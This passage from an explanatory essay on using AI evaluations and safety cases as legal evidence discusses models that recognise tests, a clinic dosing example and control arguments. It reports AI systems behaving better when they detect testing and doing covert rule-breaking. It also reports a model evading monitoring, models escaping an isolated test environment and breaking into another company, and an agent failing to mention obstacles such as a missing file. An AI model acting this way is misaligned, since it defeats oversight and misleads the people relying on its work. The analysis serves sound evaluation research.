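The usual calculation would then put the failure rate below 1%, when it is actually 2%. A model that failed 0.1% of the time everywhere would have the same 74% chance of passing, so the clean result does not help distinguish the safe model from the unsafe one.

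The outcome depends heavily on how many of the tests the model recognises:

| Share of tests recognised | Failure rate during testing | Chance of 300 tests without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.2% |
| Half | 1.05% | 4% |
| 90% | 0.29% | 42% |
| All | 0.1% | 74% |

A test can be useful without being perfectly disguised. If half of the cases pass for real ones, the developer will usually catch a bad model. Running more tests of the same recognisable kind does not help much. With 3,000 of them, the developer would expect about three failures and would conclude, more confidently than before, that the failure rate was about 0.1%.

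*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models recognise tests, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for a simple human baseline. The models in the study are now well over a year old.

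Models can behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models to avoid covert rule-breaking, and the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. Covert actions became less common when the researchers altered the models' written reasoning to strengthen that idea, and more common when they altered it to weaken the idea. So the training probably reduced covert rule-breaking by less than the drop to 0.4% suggests, though the researchers could not say how much less.

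The newest evidence supports the same conclusion. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report that OpenAI published with the model in November 2026, describes more signs than before that the model knew it was being evaluated, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes it in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*. The card also reports that the model was better at evading monitoring in some tests. Signs that a model knows it is being evaluated are an imperfect measure, because it may recognise a test without leaving a written trace, or mention a test when there is none. A model can also cause harm by mistaking a real situation for a test, as in Irregular's accident, where the model apparently treated a real website as a simulated one.

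The clinic can test the dosing software fairly well by running it silently on real patients' data while doctors prescribe as before, then comparing its doses with theirs. Because the inputs are real, little in them distinguishes the test from ordinary use. If the true failure rate is 2%, 300 such cases would reveal at least one failure 99.8% of the time. Silent testing is harder with agents, because an agent has to book the flight or move the money before anyone can see all the consequences. A developer can instead replay records of real tasks in a copy of the system, but differences between the copy and the real system may show that it is a test.

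A party that relies on test results should at least say how often the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested, and whether it behaved differently when it did. If the vendor has never checked for this, an opposing expert can easily question the results on that ground.

### What the tests of GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 found

Evaluations can still catch serious problems in advanced models. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. These are two of the five failures, and OpenAI found them before the public could use the model.

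OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, it more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file. This matters to anyone who relies on an agent's work. If an agent summarises nine contracts without mentioning that it could not open the tenth, the client may lose a great deal of money even if every summary is accurate. OpenAI says that extra instructions in its coding agent substantially reduce the problem, but deployers of other products would need to test whether similar instructions work for them.

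These results suggest that testing can reveal alignment-relevant failures, but they came from specialised evaluations that the developer chose to run. A court that asked only for accuracy figures, approval ratings and a log of human reviews would have seen nothing wrong with the GPT-4o update, and little wrong with agents that stole their answers. The legal standards are flexible enough to include better tests. The requirement of "sufficiently similar" circumstances can cover evaluation awareness, and reasonable care can cover sycophancy now that the risk is widely known. But someone has to raise these issues, and most deployers and judges would not currently know to do so.

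It is also unclear whether liability contributed to the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said publicly that the model did not meet its own standards. In August the company had announced stricter alignment requirements, which it attributed to the Hugging Face incident and to the abilities of its upcoming Astra model. Neither statement appears to mention lawsuits. Legal pressure may well have contributed, since Florida had sued by then and 15 attorneys general had written their letter, and a company in litigation has good reasons not to say so. But the more direct explanation is that OpenAI's models had just broken into another company.

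### Safety cases as evidence

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announces that the company now uses safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain has required them for offshore oil installations since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people in 1988. Unlike a test report, a safety case has to explain why the results justify going ahead.

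The clinic's safety case might rest on four claims:

| Claim | Evidence | How an opponent might attack it |
|---|---|---|
| The software calculates doses correctly | 3,000 past cases without a dangerous dose | The cases included hardly any children |
| A doctor's wrong suggestion does not change the dose | 300 past cases with a wrong suggestion added | Real doctors are more insistent |
| The tests predict real use | 300 live cases, run silently | Rare problems would not show up |
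| No dose above a fixed limit reaches a patient | A separate, simple program blocks it | The limit is too high for some patients |

This format is useful to a court mainly because it makes the reasoning explicit. A claimant can challenge each claim separately, and the clinic cannot quietly use evidence for the first claim as if it proved the second. The format also shows how uncertainty accumulates. If the four claims are independent and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is about 81%.

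Unlike the other claims, the claim about the fixed limit does not depend on how the model behaves. Even a model that recognised every test could not get a dose past the block. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) calls this a control argument, and distinguishes it from arguments that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe or that it can be trusted. Control arguments are probably the most useful kind for a judge, who can understand a limit on doses or payments without understanding the model. But they depend on the controls working. OpenAI believed that its test environment was isolated, and its models found a way out. Anyone testing such a barrier needs to use an attacker at least as capable as the model behind it.

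Safety cases have also failed badly. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger. The people who prepared the actual safety case had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. A developer about to launch a popular product is under at least as much temptation to assume from the start that the product is safe.

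Vague commitments are another problem, because a court cannot easily hold a developer to a promise that has two reasonable meanings. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reports that the company denies this and says the wording of its safety framework was ambiguous. A safety case would be much better evidence of care if the developer wrote down in advance which results would stop the release, had an independent team look for flaws in the argument, and recorded what that team found.
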